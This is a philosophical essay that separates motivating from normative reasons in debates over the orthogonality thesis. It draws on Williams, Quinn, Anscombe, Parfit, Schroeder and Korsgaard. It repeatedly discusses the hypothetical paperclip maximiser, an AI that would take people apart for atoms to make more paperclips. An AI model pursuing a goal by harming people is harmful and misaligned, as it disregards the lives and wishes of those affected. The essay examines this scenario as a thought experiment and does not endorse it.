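# Motivating and normative reasons in the orthogonality thesis

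## Reasons that move an agent and reasons that favour an action

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in principle have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at taking effective means to one's ends, together with the prediction and planning this requires. (Philosophers also use "instrumental rationality" to mean conformity with the norm that one should take such means.) The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where a point's position along one of two perpendicular axes leaves its position along the other open. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent some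 chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It learns chemistry and economics because they help it make paperclips. It would take people apart for their atoms if that raised the count, and it would do so without hatred or any false belief about what people are. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the idea of such an agent is coherent, and making the agent more intelligent would not guarantee that it came to prefer something better. The thesis matters in AI safety because it removes one ground for expecting a very intelligent machine to be benevolent without anyone having made it so.

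Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis tend to argue about the paperclip-making machine in terms of reasons. They ask whether it has a reason to make paperclips and whether it has a reason to stop. "Reason" has more than one meaning in these questions, and an argument can switch between meanings without anyone noticing.

### The man who drinks petrol

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man believes the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

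Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that a man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it. The natural thing to say is that he has no reason and only thinks he has one. But Williams also sees some case for saying that he has a reason, because if he drinks the petrol, we can explain why, and the explanation has the same form it would have had if the drink had been gin.

Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way's *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised 2024) distinguishes three questions that a "reason" can answer. Separating them makes the puzzle easier.

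A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it or responds to it. Suppose a man is about to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains petrol. He has no normative reason to drink, or at least not the one he thinks he has. The petrol is an excellent reason for him to leave the glass alone, even though he doesn't know about it.

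His motivating reason is the consideration in light of which he acts, or what he saw in the action. It explains the action from his point of view, and it may be a bad reason. Here, his reason is that the stuff is gin. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood like this can strictly be someone's reason or only an apparent reason, but on either view he acted on it.

The fact that the man believed the stuff was gin is one correct explanation of why he drank it. This differs from his motivating reason, because he was thinking about the drink and not about his own beliefs. Alvarez and Way make the point with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, while the fact that he believes in it explains what he does. Other reasons are merely explanatory. Suppose someone had stored the petrol in an old gin bottle,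 and a heavy cold had taken away the man's sense of smell. Both facts would help explain why he drank, but neither favours drinking the petrol or enters his thinking.

A single consideration can be both a normative and a motivating reason. In another of Alvarez and Way's examples, a finance minister introduces a sugar tax because it will reduce obesity in children, which is both a good reason for the tax and her reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Good reasons would still favour the tax, but hers would not be one of them.

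Normative reasons also vary in strength. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass somebody is a reason not to, and perhaps a stronger one. So "she has a reason to do it" is a much weaker statement than "she ought to do it".

In this vocabulary, reasons are considerations, and a goal is part of what makes a consideration matter to the agent, so a goal is not itself a motivating reason. The paperclip maximiser's goal is that there be more paperclips, and its motivating reason for buying a steelworks is that the steelworks would yield more of them. This is an instrumental reason, a reason to do something because it serves a goal one has. The term is ambiguous, because a writer may mean that the goal makes the purchase worthwhile for the machine, or may only be predicting that the machine will buy the steelworks.

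The petrol drinker is mistaken about a fact, and he would put the glass down if told. An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, describes a figure called Galahad who is harder to correct. His reasons also explain what he does without justifying it, but this is partly because his beliefs are false and partly because his ends are indefensible. The paperclip maximiser resembles Galahad without the false beliefs. If anything is wrong with its reasons, the fault must lie in its goal, and the petrol case cannot show whether a goal can be at fault in that way.

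### Three claims that sound alike

People discussing the machine often say that it "has a reason" to make paperclips and "has no reason" to spare anyone. Either statement can be about what moves the machine or about what counts in favour of its actions. Separating these readings gives three claims.

- *The motivational claim*: more or less any final goal could drive a highly capable agent.
- *The goals-suffice claim*: having a final goal, whatever its content, gives the agent a normative reason to pursue it.
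- *The only-goals claim*: an agent has no normative reasons except those that its own goals give it.

The orthogonality thesis is the motivational claim, extended to nearly every level of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its proponents, presents it in *Orthogonality Thesis* as "a descriptive statement about reality, not a normative assertion". *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares it with David Hume's eighteenth-century thesis that reason and morality are independent, but notes that "intelligence" and "final goals" carry less evaluative content than "reason" and "morality".

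Motivating and normative reasons are easy to confuse. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which criticises the orthogonality thesis, first describes values as "the criteria that determine which goals are worth pursuing" and soon afterwards as what determines which goals an agent pursues. The first description is normative and the second is about motivation. They differ because an agent can pursue a goal that isn't worth pursuing, as a compulsive gambler does.

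None of the three claims entails another. For example, a philosopher might think that reasons come from value, so that a fact favours an action when it helps explain how the action would bring about something good. She can accept that somebody could build a paperclip maximiser, but hold that it has no reason to make its billionth paperclip and a very strong reason to leave people alone. On her view, the motivational claim is true and the other two are false.

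Suppose that every possible mind above a certain level of ability ends up with companionship as its only final goal, because of some quirk in how minds work. The motivational claim would then be false, but it could still be true that whatever an agent wants gives it a reason and that nothing else does.

It is possible to accept either of the two normative claims and reject the other. A stamp collector's goal may give her a reason to cross town for a rare stamp, while a child drowning in the canal on the way gives her a reason to stop, whatever she cares about. Someone who holds both views accepts the goals-suffice claim and rejects the only-goals claim. The opposite combination is possible for a theorist considering a man whose final goal is to drink a can of paint. The theorist can hold that all the man's reasons come from his goals but deny that this goal gives him one, perhaps because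 it would not survive a vivid grasp of what drinking paint is like. Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* (2008, revised 2017), explain that the claim that every reason needs a link to the agent's motivation states a necessary condition for having a reason, and that examples like the paint drinker count only against a sufficient one.

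People conflate the two normative claims partly because the simplest theory contains both. Williams calls it the "sub-Humean model": someone has a reason to do a thing if and only if doing it will serve some desire of theirs. The "if" half is the goals-suffice claim, and the "only if" half is the only-goals claim. Williams thinks the model is too simple and uses the petrol example to show why. The man wants to drink what is in front of him, and drinking it would satisfy that want, but he has no reason to drink it because the want rests on a false belief. This does not refute the goals-suffice claim, since wanting that particular drink is not a final goal. Whether final goals always give reasons is a separate dispute.

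### From reasons to behaviour

Even if there were a strong normative reason not to turn people into paperclips, and it applied to every agent whatever its goals, we could not infer from this alone what a paperclip maximiser would do. We would also need a bridge premise: a sufficiently intelligent agent recognises the normative reasons that apply to it and is moved by them.

The premise does appear in the literature. *Against Coercion* (2026) begins from moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. It holds that such truths amount to an "ought" that any rational agent "might recognize as binding". It later predicts, more firmly, that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI "will align" with the objective values regardless of what its designers want. Getting from "might recognize" to "will align" takes much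 more argument, unless "genuine moral agent" already means an agent that acts on what it recognises. A post on the blog of Oxford University Press (2015) is more tentative, suggesting that superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that perhaps this knowledge "reliably transforms every rational agent's desires".

The bridge premise has two steps, and either can fail.

The first is recognition. Knowing a fact is different from knowing that it counts for or against something. The petrol drinker lacks the first kind of knowledge. A machine that could forecast a person's suffering to the second would have it, but might still not treat suffering as counting against anything. More intelligence helps an agent learn ordinary facts. It helps an agent learn what those facts count for or against only if there are truths about reasons and skill at prediction and planning is a way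 of finding them. Anyone who relies on the premise needs to argue for both conditions.

The second step is motivation. Connie Rosati's *Moral Motivation* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the amoralist, a person who seems rational and strong-willed and makes moral judgments like everyone else, but is utterly indifferent to them. If amoralists are possible, recognizing a moral reason does not guarantee any motivation to act on it.

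The strength of moral motivation also matters. J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that knowledge of the Form of the Good, Plato's eternal standard of goodness, shows people what to do and ensures that they do it, whatever else they may want. If moral knowledge motivated that strongly, a paperclip maximiser that had it would behave well. But Rosati reports that contemporary philosophers reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. If moral motivation is weaker, a machine could be slightly inclined to spare people but fail to do so because it is far more strongly inclined to make paperclips.

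Moral realism does not imply that every mind will grasp moral truths, or that a mind that grasps them will care about them. A stronger position, which Yudkowsky names "universalist moral internalism", directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis. It holds that what is right must, by definition, motivate any being that understands it. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise treats the moral objection to the thesis as combining the view that there are objective moral facts with the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate.

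### Humeans and internalists

Four doctrines from moral philosophy are relevant to these claims. Their names are easy to confuse, and two are named after Hume, although scholars dispute whether he held either.

According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, beliefs never move an agent to act without some desire. This supports the motivational claim because it rules out one way that learning could give an intelligent agent new motives. Bostrom appeals to the theory for this purpose, though he says his thesis does not depend on it. The support is limited, since a Humean could still believe that every highly intelligent agent has some particular desire, such as the desire to do whatever it has reason to do.

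According to the *Humean theory of reasons*, all of an agent's normative reasons depend on its desires or goals. This restates the only-goals claim, and it does not predict which goals a superintelligence would have. It also does not follow from the theory of motivation alone. The classical argument adds the premise that a reason must be capable of moving the agent who has it, and Finlay and Schroeder doubt that any one sense of "capable" makes both premises plausible without begging the question.

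*Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Motivational internalists say that the amoralist is insincere or does not really understand moral words, while externalists think she could exist. Internalism supports the second step of the bridge premise for moral judgments, so it threatens the motivational claim only if the first step is also established and the motivation is shown to be strong enough.

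*Reasons internalism* is a view about having a reason, not about judging that one has it. It holds that something is a normative reason for an agent only if it connects suitably with what could motivate that agent. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story, whose family insist that he must become a soldier because his ancestors were. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams holds that if sound deliberation from Owen's existing motives could not lead him to join up, he has no reason to join, and his family are bluffing when they say he does.

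Williams's version leads towards the only-goals claim, at least if "goals" covers loyalties and emotional dispositions as well as desires. Other versions do not. Christine Korsgaard connects reasons with what would motivate a practically rational agent, and that might be the same for everyone. On her approach the bridge premise is nearly true of fully rational agents, because responding to reasons is part of being rational. It is then hard to say whether a machine that is merely superb at planning counts as fully rational.

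### Writing the argument out twice

One can test any argument about orthogonality that uses the word "reason" by replacing the word with "motivating reason" throughout, and then with "normative reason" throughout. The argument is sound if, in at least one version, the premises are true and the conclusion follows. If the premises look true only in one version and the conclusion follows only in the other, the argument was appealing only because "reason" was ambiguous.

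A philosopher can distinguish motivating from normative reasons and still think they are connected. Williams, for example, holds that something can be a reason for action only if people could act for that reason, so that it could help explain what they do. But an argument that relies on such a connection must state it as a premise, so that others can dispute it.

Take this argument about the paperclip maximiser: it has no reason to stop, so it will not stop.

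If the reasons are motivating reasons, the premise is that no consideration moves the machine to stop or ever will. The conclusion then follows, leaving aside power cuts and human intervention. The premise is plausible for most situations but not all, because the machine would halt one production line if that freed steel for a better one. But the premise is already a prediction about what the machine will do. Someone who suspects that a superintelligence would see that paperclips are pointless and give them up has no more grounds to accept the premise than the conclusion.

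If the reasons are normative, the premise becomes the substantial philosophical thesis that nothing counts in favour of the machine's stopping. A believer in the only-goals claim may accept this, but many others will say that the lives of the people the machine is about to dismantle count heavily in favour of stopping. Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that the machine won't stop. Agents sometimes do things they have no normative reason to do, as the petrol drinker did when he drank, so the machine might stop anyway. Adding the bridge premise would not make the inference valid, because that premise is that an agent's reasons will move it, not that nothing else will.

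The original sentence sounds better than either copy because readers take the premise as a judgement about what the machine's goal makes reasonable and the conclusion as a prediction based on its motives.

Critics of the thesis argue the reverse, that the machine has a reason to stop and so will stop if it is intelligent enough. If they mean a motivating reason, the premise assumes what is in dispute, and the motive to stop might still be weaker than the motive to carry on. If they mean a normative reason, many people would accept the premise, since the lives at stake seem reason enough, but the conclusion does not follow as it stands. The critic's case then depends on the bridge premise, which this time would make the inference valid, provided both of its steps hold and the motivation is strong enough to win.

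## Does having a goal give an agent a reason to pursue it?

According to the goals-suffice claim, any final goal gives its owner a normative reason to pursue it. The example of the petrol drinker cannot test this claim, because he wanted the petrol only through a mistake. A better test case is someone who makes no mistakes and pursues something pointless for its own sake. Philosophers have invented several such people, and a coherent paperclip maximiser resembles each of them in some respects.

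### A man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) describes a man who is disposed, other things being equal, to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news, or any other sound. Quinn argues that this disposition doesn't give the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio when he would lose nothing by doing so. The disposition may help explain what causes him to turn on a particular radio, but in Quinn's words "it does not make the act sensible".

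The example challenges a popular view that a desire is simply a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. The radio man has a state like that. If he has no reason to turn on radios, being in such a state is not enough to give anyone a reason to act.

Quinn offers the verdict without much argument. Smithies and Weiss try to supply an argument in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They stipulate that the man acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. They then propose that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection alone, that he has one. By reasons, they mean those that depend on what makes sense given a person's limited information. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't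 enjoy turning radios on and isn't benefiting anybody, so the reasonable conclusion is that there is nothing to be said for turning them on.

Only part of this applies to the paperclip maximiser. Smithies and Weiss point out that the radio man can discover his disposition only by watching what he does. That isn't true of a machine that plans decades ahead, since it presumably needs some representation of what it is planning for. They also say that a mere disposition to act in some way doesn't count in favour of acting that way. This would apply to the machine, but it is very close to Quinn's verdict, and anyone who believes the goals-suffice claim won't accept it.

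Their diagnosis is that the radio man lacks feeling. On their account, desires give us reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted or averse to things, and a creature with no such feelings could have states that motivate it exactly as ours motivate us. People usually describe the paperclip maximiser without mentioning feelings. On this view, the machine has some reason to make paperclips if it feels drawn to them, but otherwise it has no reason and, strictly speaking, no desire to make them, even if its factories look the same.

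The radio man could found a company to manufacture radios so that there would be more of them to turn on. He would then be a much better planner, but it is hard to see how the planning could make turning on radios any more sensible. The problem therefore seems to remain even if, as a defender of the goals-suffice claim might reply, flicking switches is too primitive to count as having a final goal.

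### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), considers a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose but just because he wants it. Anscombe thinks that anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he finds desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or it delights him, or he wants something to call his own. Anscombe thinks it would be nonsense for him to reply that no such description is necessary because philosophers have taught that people can want anything.

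Anscombe asks for a description that shows what attracts the agent to the object. The object need not be good, and wicked people can meet this demand. She allows that Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good, can say what he sees in it, namely that his will remains unsubmissive.

It isn't clear that the paperclip maximiser could say what is desirable about paperclips. It could answer that making them increases their number, but this only restates the goal. The maximiser isn't described as finding paperclips beautiful or pleasant to have around. Anscombe's example raises a different doubt from Quinn's. Quinn accepts that a brute disposition moves the radio man but denies that it gives him a reason, whereas Anscombe doubts that the mud man has described a want at all.

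### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the most famous of these characters. He is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. Given a choice between a painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

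Parfit rules out anything that might excuse the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels the pain. He has no superstitions about Tuesdays and knows that the days of the week are a convention. His indifference is a brute fact about him.

Parfit describes a man who prefers the worse of two pains only because it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, since the day on which a pain falls is no reason to prefer it. If he is right, someone can know all the relevant facts and take effective means to what he wants, and still be irrational because of what he wants. Bostrom uses the example in his 2012 paper.

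Sharon Street disagrees in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). On her view, an agent's reasons depend on its own values. She applies this even to "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary agents whose values are bizarre or horrible but fit together perfectly.

The philosopher Richard Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man is indifferent only in advance. On Monday he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, but at midnight his preferences change, and he regrets the arrangement and tries to undo it. Something has gone wrong with this man, but the problem may be that his preferences on the two days conflict, rather than that he values the wrong thing.

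On the other reading, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, is also indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. Some odd evolutionary history has given Indy a weekly psychological cycle, and on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't really suffer then, so scheduling the operation for a Tuesday seems quite sensible.

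Chappell objects that Indy doesn't have the attitude in dispute. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his preferences may depend on a difference in how pain feels to him, when the example was supposed to be about the day of the week. The proper case is a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such.

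Chappell then offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would produce the Tuesday experience, convincing Indy that it is Wednesday if necessary. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is intuitively as irrational as ever. This conclusion rests on intuition, because Street could accept that Indy picks Tuesday and say that an agent who really had this preference, steadily and on full reflection, would be alien but not mistaken.

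The paperclip maximiser is more like the man in Chappell's version than the one in Parfit's original. Its goal is about paperclips as such and doesn't change at midnight. If Chappell's intuition is correct, an agent can be steady and well informed and still have an irrational preference.

But the Tuesday man already cares about his own pain and ignores a seventh of it for no reason, whereas the paperclip maximiser doesn't ignore anything it cares about. A closer parallel would be a machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible but gave no weight to those made on Tuesdays. If the man's fault is making an arbitrary exception, the ordinary paperclip maximiser doesn't share it, because "more paperclips" is a simple goal with no exceptions. To find fault with the maximiser, we need the stronger principle that some things are worth pursuing and others aren't, whatever an agent cares about.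 Parfit believes this, but his example doesn't establish it.

The right principle is hard to find even for attitudes to time. Most of us would rather have our suffering behind us than ahead of us, and we don't ordinarily think this is irrational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense treats some ways of caring about time as rational and others as irrational, and that these verdicts are surprisingly hard to justify.

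### Where reasons come from

Bernard Williams would have denied that the Tuesday man must have a reason to choose Wednesday. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal and external reasons*, Henry Sidgwick thought that reason requires us to value all times equally, whereas Williams thought that a person has a reason to treat the distant future as seriously as the near future only if he happens to be psychologically prudent in that way. The Tuesday man does care about pain on the other six days, so vividly imagining pain on a Tuesday might lead him to care about that too. If no sound deliberation from his existing motives could make him care, then on Williams's view he has no reason to change his plans.

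One argument for Williams's view is that it is unclear what we add by saying that someone has a reason to do something when nothing in their motives could lead them to do it. In "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" he discusses a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call the man selfish and brutal, and say that things would be better if he behaved differently. But if nothing in his motives could lead him to treat her well, Williams thinks we should not add that he has a reason to. People threatened by a paperclip maximiser could likewise think it dreadful, and do everything possible to stop it, without holding that it has a reason to stop. But Williams also came to think that a sound deliberative route from an agent's motives to an action is enough to give the agent a reason for it. The paperclip maximiser obviously has such a route to making paperclips, so on this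 view it has a reason to make them.

Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) defends the goals-suffice claim more directly. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder generalises from cases like this to the view that a fact is a reason for someone to do something when the fact helps explain why doing that would promote the object of one of her desires. (Philosophers disagree about what counts as promoting something.) On his view, no desire is too silly to generate a reason, though the reason may be extremely weak.

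The problem with this view is that it gives people far too many reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), you have a reason to improve your college's policy, but any change requires unanimity and an old don resists every change, so you would have to kill him. It sounds wrong to say that you have any reason to kill the don. Schroeder and Joseph Raz think that it may sound wrong even if it is true, because people don't usually mention a reason when other considerations vastly outweigh it. Other philosophers dispute this explanation.

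Schroeder could explain Quinn's verdict in the same way, by saying that the radio man's reason is so weak that we mistake it for no reason. This is less convincing than it is for the don. Killing the don is monstrous, so the reasons against it easily outweigh a small reason for it. Turning on the radios in Quinn's example has no drawbacks, so even the weakest reason should make it seem mildly sensible, but to most people it doesn't seem so. A defender of Schroeder can either insist that it is mildly sensible or say that the radio man's disposition doesn't amount to a desire. The second reply would require explaining what a desire is and whether the paperclip maximiser has one.

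If the paperclip maximiser has a desire, then it has a reason to make paperclips, according to Schroeder's theory. But Schroeder denies that the weight of a reason is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so the machine's single-mindedness does not make its reason strong.

An agent might also have reasons to do things other than pursue its goal. Finlay and Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a tension between three attractive ideas: that some actions are wrong for everybody whatever they want, that an action is wrong for someone only if she has a reason not to do it, and that all reasons depend on desires. Someone who orders a genocide may have no desire that holding back would serve, in which case the last two ideas imply that the order isn't wrong for her. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, explains how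 Schroeder hopes to resolve this tension. Some actions could in principle promote an agent's goals whatever those goals are, and then everybody would have a reason to do them. Schroeder can therefore accept both that goals suffice for reasons and that only goals give them, while leaving room for a machine with an inhuman goal to have a moral reason. It is unclear whether sparing people would promote every possible goal, and the goal of making paperclips is a reason to doubt it.

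Parfit (2001), by contrast, argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that reasons come from the objects of our desires and never from the desires themselves. He thinks most people believe otherwise because we mostly want things that are worth having, so we usually do have a reason to get what we want. But the reason is whatever makes the thing worth having, and it would be a reason even if we didn't want the thing. A reason can also depend on a desire without coming from it. If satisfying a whim would be pleasant, or leaving it unsatisfied would be distracting, then the pleasure or the distraction gives us the reason. This covers Ronnie quite well, since he will enjoy the dancing, but not the radio man, who gets nothing out of his radios. On this view, the paperclip maximiser has a reason to make paperclips only if they are worth making, or if it would feel something like enjoyment at making them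 or frustration at not making them.

Hull's *Empirical and Rational Normativity* quotes an argument from Parfit's later book *On What Matters*. We can often justify one desire by another, as when someone wants money because she wants a house. But any such chain begins with a desire that no other desire gives us reason to have, and Parfit thinks we can't defensibly claim that such a desire gives us reasons. Hull replies that every justification has to start somewhere. Euclid's axioms support his theorems although nothing more basic supports the axioms. This is a fair reply to the claim that unsupported starting points can never support anything, but it doesn't make every starting point acceptable. A geometer can also prove theorems from axioms picked at random, and we wouldn't rely on those theorems to build a bridge.

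Parfit's better argument is about agony. If every desire that survived ideal deliberation gave us reasons, then someone who wanted to be in agony for its own sake could have a decisive reason to bring it about. Parfit finds this incredible. He adds that desire-based theories have no grounds for counting some of these desires and ignoring others, and he concludes that none of them gives us any reason. Street is willing to accept strange reasons for sufficiently strange agents, and Schroeder can deny that the reason would be decisive. But refuting the goals-suffice claim takes much less than Parfit's full conclusion. The claim covers final goals "whatever their content", so a single goal that gives no reason refutes it. The desire for agony is a strong candidate. The desire for paperclips is another if goals can fail to give reasons because they are worthless, and not only because they are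 bad for the agent.

### Can the instrumental norm stand alone?

Another argument that the paperclip maximiser has a reason to make paperclips doesn't depend on any theory of desire. Rationality requires us to take the means to our ends. The machine has an end and knows the means, so it seems that it ought to take them.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) remarks that most philosophers find the requirement to take the means to our ends uncontroversial and say nothing about where its authority comes from. She concludes that we can't be under this requirement unless there are also ends we are required to have.

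Korsgaard argues roughly as follows. Suppose the only requirement of practical reason were to take the means to one's ends. Someone who intends to save her teeth but avoids the dentist out of fear seems to violate that requirement. But if her ends are whatever she is moved to pursue, then avoiding the dentist was her end that morning, and she pursued it effectively. On this understanding nobody could ever violate the requirement, so it wouldn't guide anyone. We therefore need to distinguish being drawn to something from committing oneself to it. Korsgaard says that to will an end is to commit oneself to realising it, which involves regarding the end as in some sense good and thinking there is a reason to pursue it. If that thought were never true, nothing would make the commitment binding.

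The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to R. Jay Wallace, is that people can pursue an end without seeing anything good in it. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that rational agents have a capacity for choice that goes beyond belief and desire, but he questions her view of what choosing involves. A smoker can light up while seeing nothing good in it, and still be clever or stupid about finding a lighter. Korsgaard's account doesn't explain why the norm of taking the means to one's ends applies to the smoker. The account may not apply to the paperclip maximiser either, since nothing in the standard story implies that the machine regards paperclips as good.

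Korsgaard also argues that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression derail her would never really will anything, and so wouldn't be an agent. But this only gives us a reason not to be incoherent all the time, and doesn't explain what is wrong with a single lapse.

Someone who is sure that there are no required ends can also accept the link she draws and conclude that nobody is required to take the means to their ends either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an interpretation on which David Hume was this kind of sceptic. Hume thought that, strictly speaking, only beliefs can be reasonable or unreasonable, so when somebody chooses bad means because of a false belief, the belief is at fault and not the choice. People often read his remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger as saying that reason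 governs only means, but on this view reason doesn't govern the choice of means either. A sceptic like this would say that the paperclip maximiser has no normative reason to make paperclips, to make them efficiently, or to spare anyone.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

Korsgaard's conclusion is controversial, but one can doubt on more modest grounds that coherence gives the machine a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he must intend to press a certain button to do so. His attitudes are coherent if he forms this intention, but not if he refuses while still intending to start the war. Whether he has any reason to press the button is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what exactly coherence requires.

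Let *E* stand for "the agent intends the end", *B* for "the agent believes that she will achieve the end only if she intends the means" and *M* for "the agent intends the means". Let O(…) mean that the agent ought to make the bracketed statement true. The principle "Take the means to your ends" has two readings.

- Narrow scope: (*E* and *B*) → O(*M*)
- Wide scope: O((*E* and *B*) → *M*)

On the narrow reading, "ought" applies only to the means, so if the agent has the end and the belief, it follows by modus ponens that she ought to intend the means. On the wide reading, which John Broome defends, "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so she can comply by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. On this reading, having the end and the belief doesn't settle whether she ought to intend the means.

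The narrow reading leads to a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, he ought to intend to kill his rival merely because he is ambitious. Rippon points out in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* that we can't solve the problem just by restricting the principle to ends people should have, because we then couldn't explain what is rational about good planning in the service of bad ends. The wide reading can explain this, because it counts a ruler as incoherent if he has an end but won't take the steps it needs, whether the end is staying in power or something admirable. But that incoherence alone doesn't mean he ought to take those steps.

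A competent paperclip maximiser intends whatever it believes necessary for making paperclips, so it satisfies the wide-scope requirement. A machine that had abandoned paperclips would also satisfy it, as would one that never had a goal. The requirement counts against wanting paperclips while refusing to buy the steel the machine believes it needs to make them, but it doesn't count in favour of wanting or making paperclips. To conclude that the machine ought to buy the steel, we would need to add that it ought to have the goal (and the belief), which is what the dispute is about.

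One reply in defense of the narrow reading is that the three ways of becoming coherent don't seem equally rational. Someone who intends to pass an exam but can't face studying could restore coherence by persuading herself that she will pass anyway. This is wishful thinking, but it satisfies the wide-scope requirement as well as studying would. The narrow reading requires her to intend to study, which seems right given her end and her belief that she must study to achieve it. Supporters of the wide reading can answer that wishful thinking violates a separate requirement on belief.

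Another reply concerns ends that the agent can't give up, and it is more troublesome because the paperclip maximiser may have such an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* considers a ruler who can't alter his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires killing his rival. He can comply with the wide-scope requirement only by intending to kill him. If he ought to comply, and if people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill his rival. On these assumptions, the wide-scope reading doesn't avoid this conclusion for an agent whose end is fixed, and a machine that couldn't alter its goal of making paperclips would have an "ought" in favour of making them.

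This argument has several weak points. It requires that the agent cannot drop its end, but a machine that could rewrite its goal and simply doesn't want to is still able to drop it. The rule about necessary means is also doubtful. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission, but if he accepts he will almost certainly never write the review, so arguably he ought not to accept. Finally, we can deny that an agent ought always to be coherent. Joseph Raz treats incoherence as a sign that someone's rational capacities are not working properly, much as blurred vision is a sign of a problem with the eyes. It is usually good for these capacities to work well. But when someone has an unalterable intention to kill his boss, there is nothing good about their working well on that occasion, and he has no reason to make sure they do.

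Raz's idea would also help the narrow-scope theorist with bootstrapping. She could say that the ruler is "required" to intend the murder only in the sense that a well-functioning planner with his end would intend it, but then the requirement no longer implies that he has a normative reason. Alternatively, she could say, as Schroeder would, that having the end gives him a very weak reason. She would then be relying on the goals-suffice claim and couldn't use the requirement to argue for it. Either way, a paperclip maximiser's coherence does not show that it has a reason to make paperclips.

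### Why the motivational claim survives

All of these positions are compatible with the motivational claim that more or less any final goal could drive a highly capable agent. Quinn's man does turn on the radios, and Parfit's man does book the operation for Tuesday. Parfit calls his man irrational, but this does not show that such a man could not exist. Parfit could likewise call the paperclip maximiser irrational without denying that it could exist. Williams, Schroeder and Street could say that the machine has a reason to make paperclips, but they would agree with Parfit about what it would do with the steel.

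The orthogonality thesis requires only that a machine pursue a goal, not that it desire the goal in the more demanding senses used by philosophers who doubt that the machine wants anything. Anscombe requires some description of what makes the object desirable, and Smithies and Weiss require feelings. But Anscombe also says that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and Smithies and Weiss explicitly allow that a creature without any feelings could have states that motivate it just as ours do. If "want" is the wrong word for what the paperclip maximiser does, using another word would not change its behaviour.

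A follower of Korsgaard could go further and say that a thing which never asks whether its end is worth pursuing is not an agent. On that definition the motivational claim might be false, but only because the definition excludes the machine. It would still be possible to build something that predicts, plans and makes paperclips extremely well. To rule that out, the Kantian would have to show that anything so good at planning must also question its ends, and that the questioning would lead it to give up paperclips. That would be a version of the bridge premise, and it does not follow from the view that the instrumental norm cannot stand alone.

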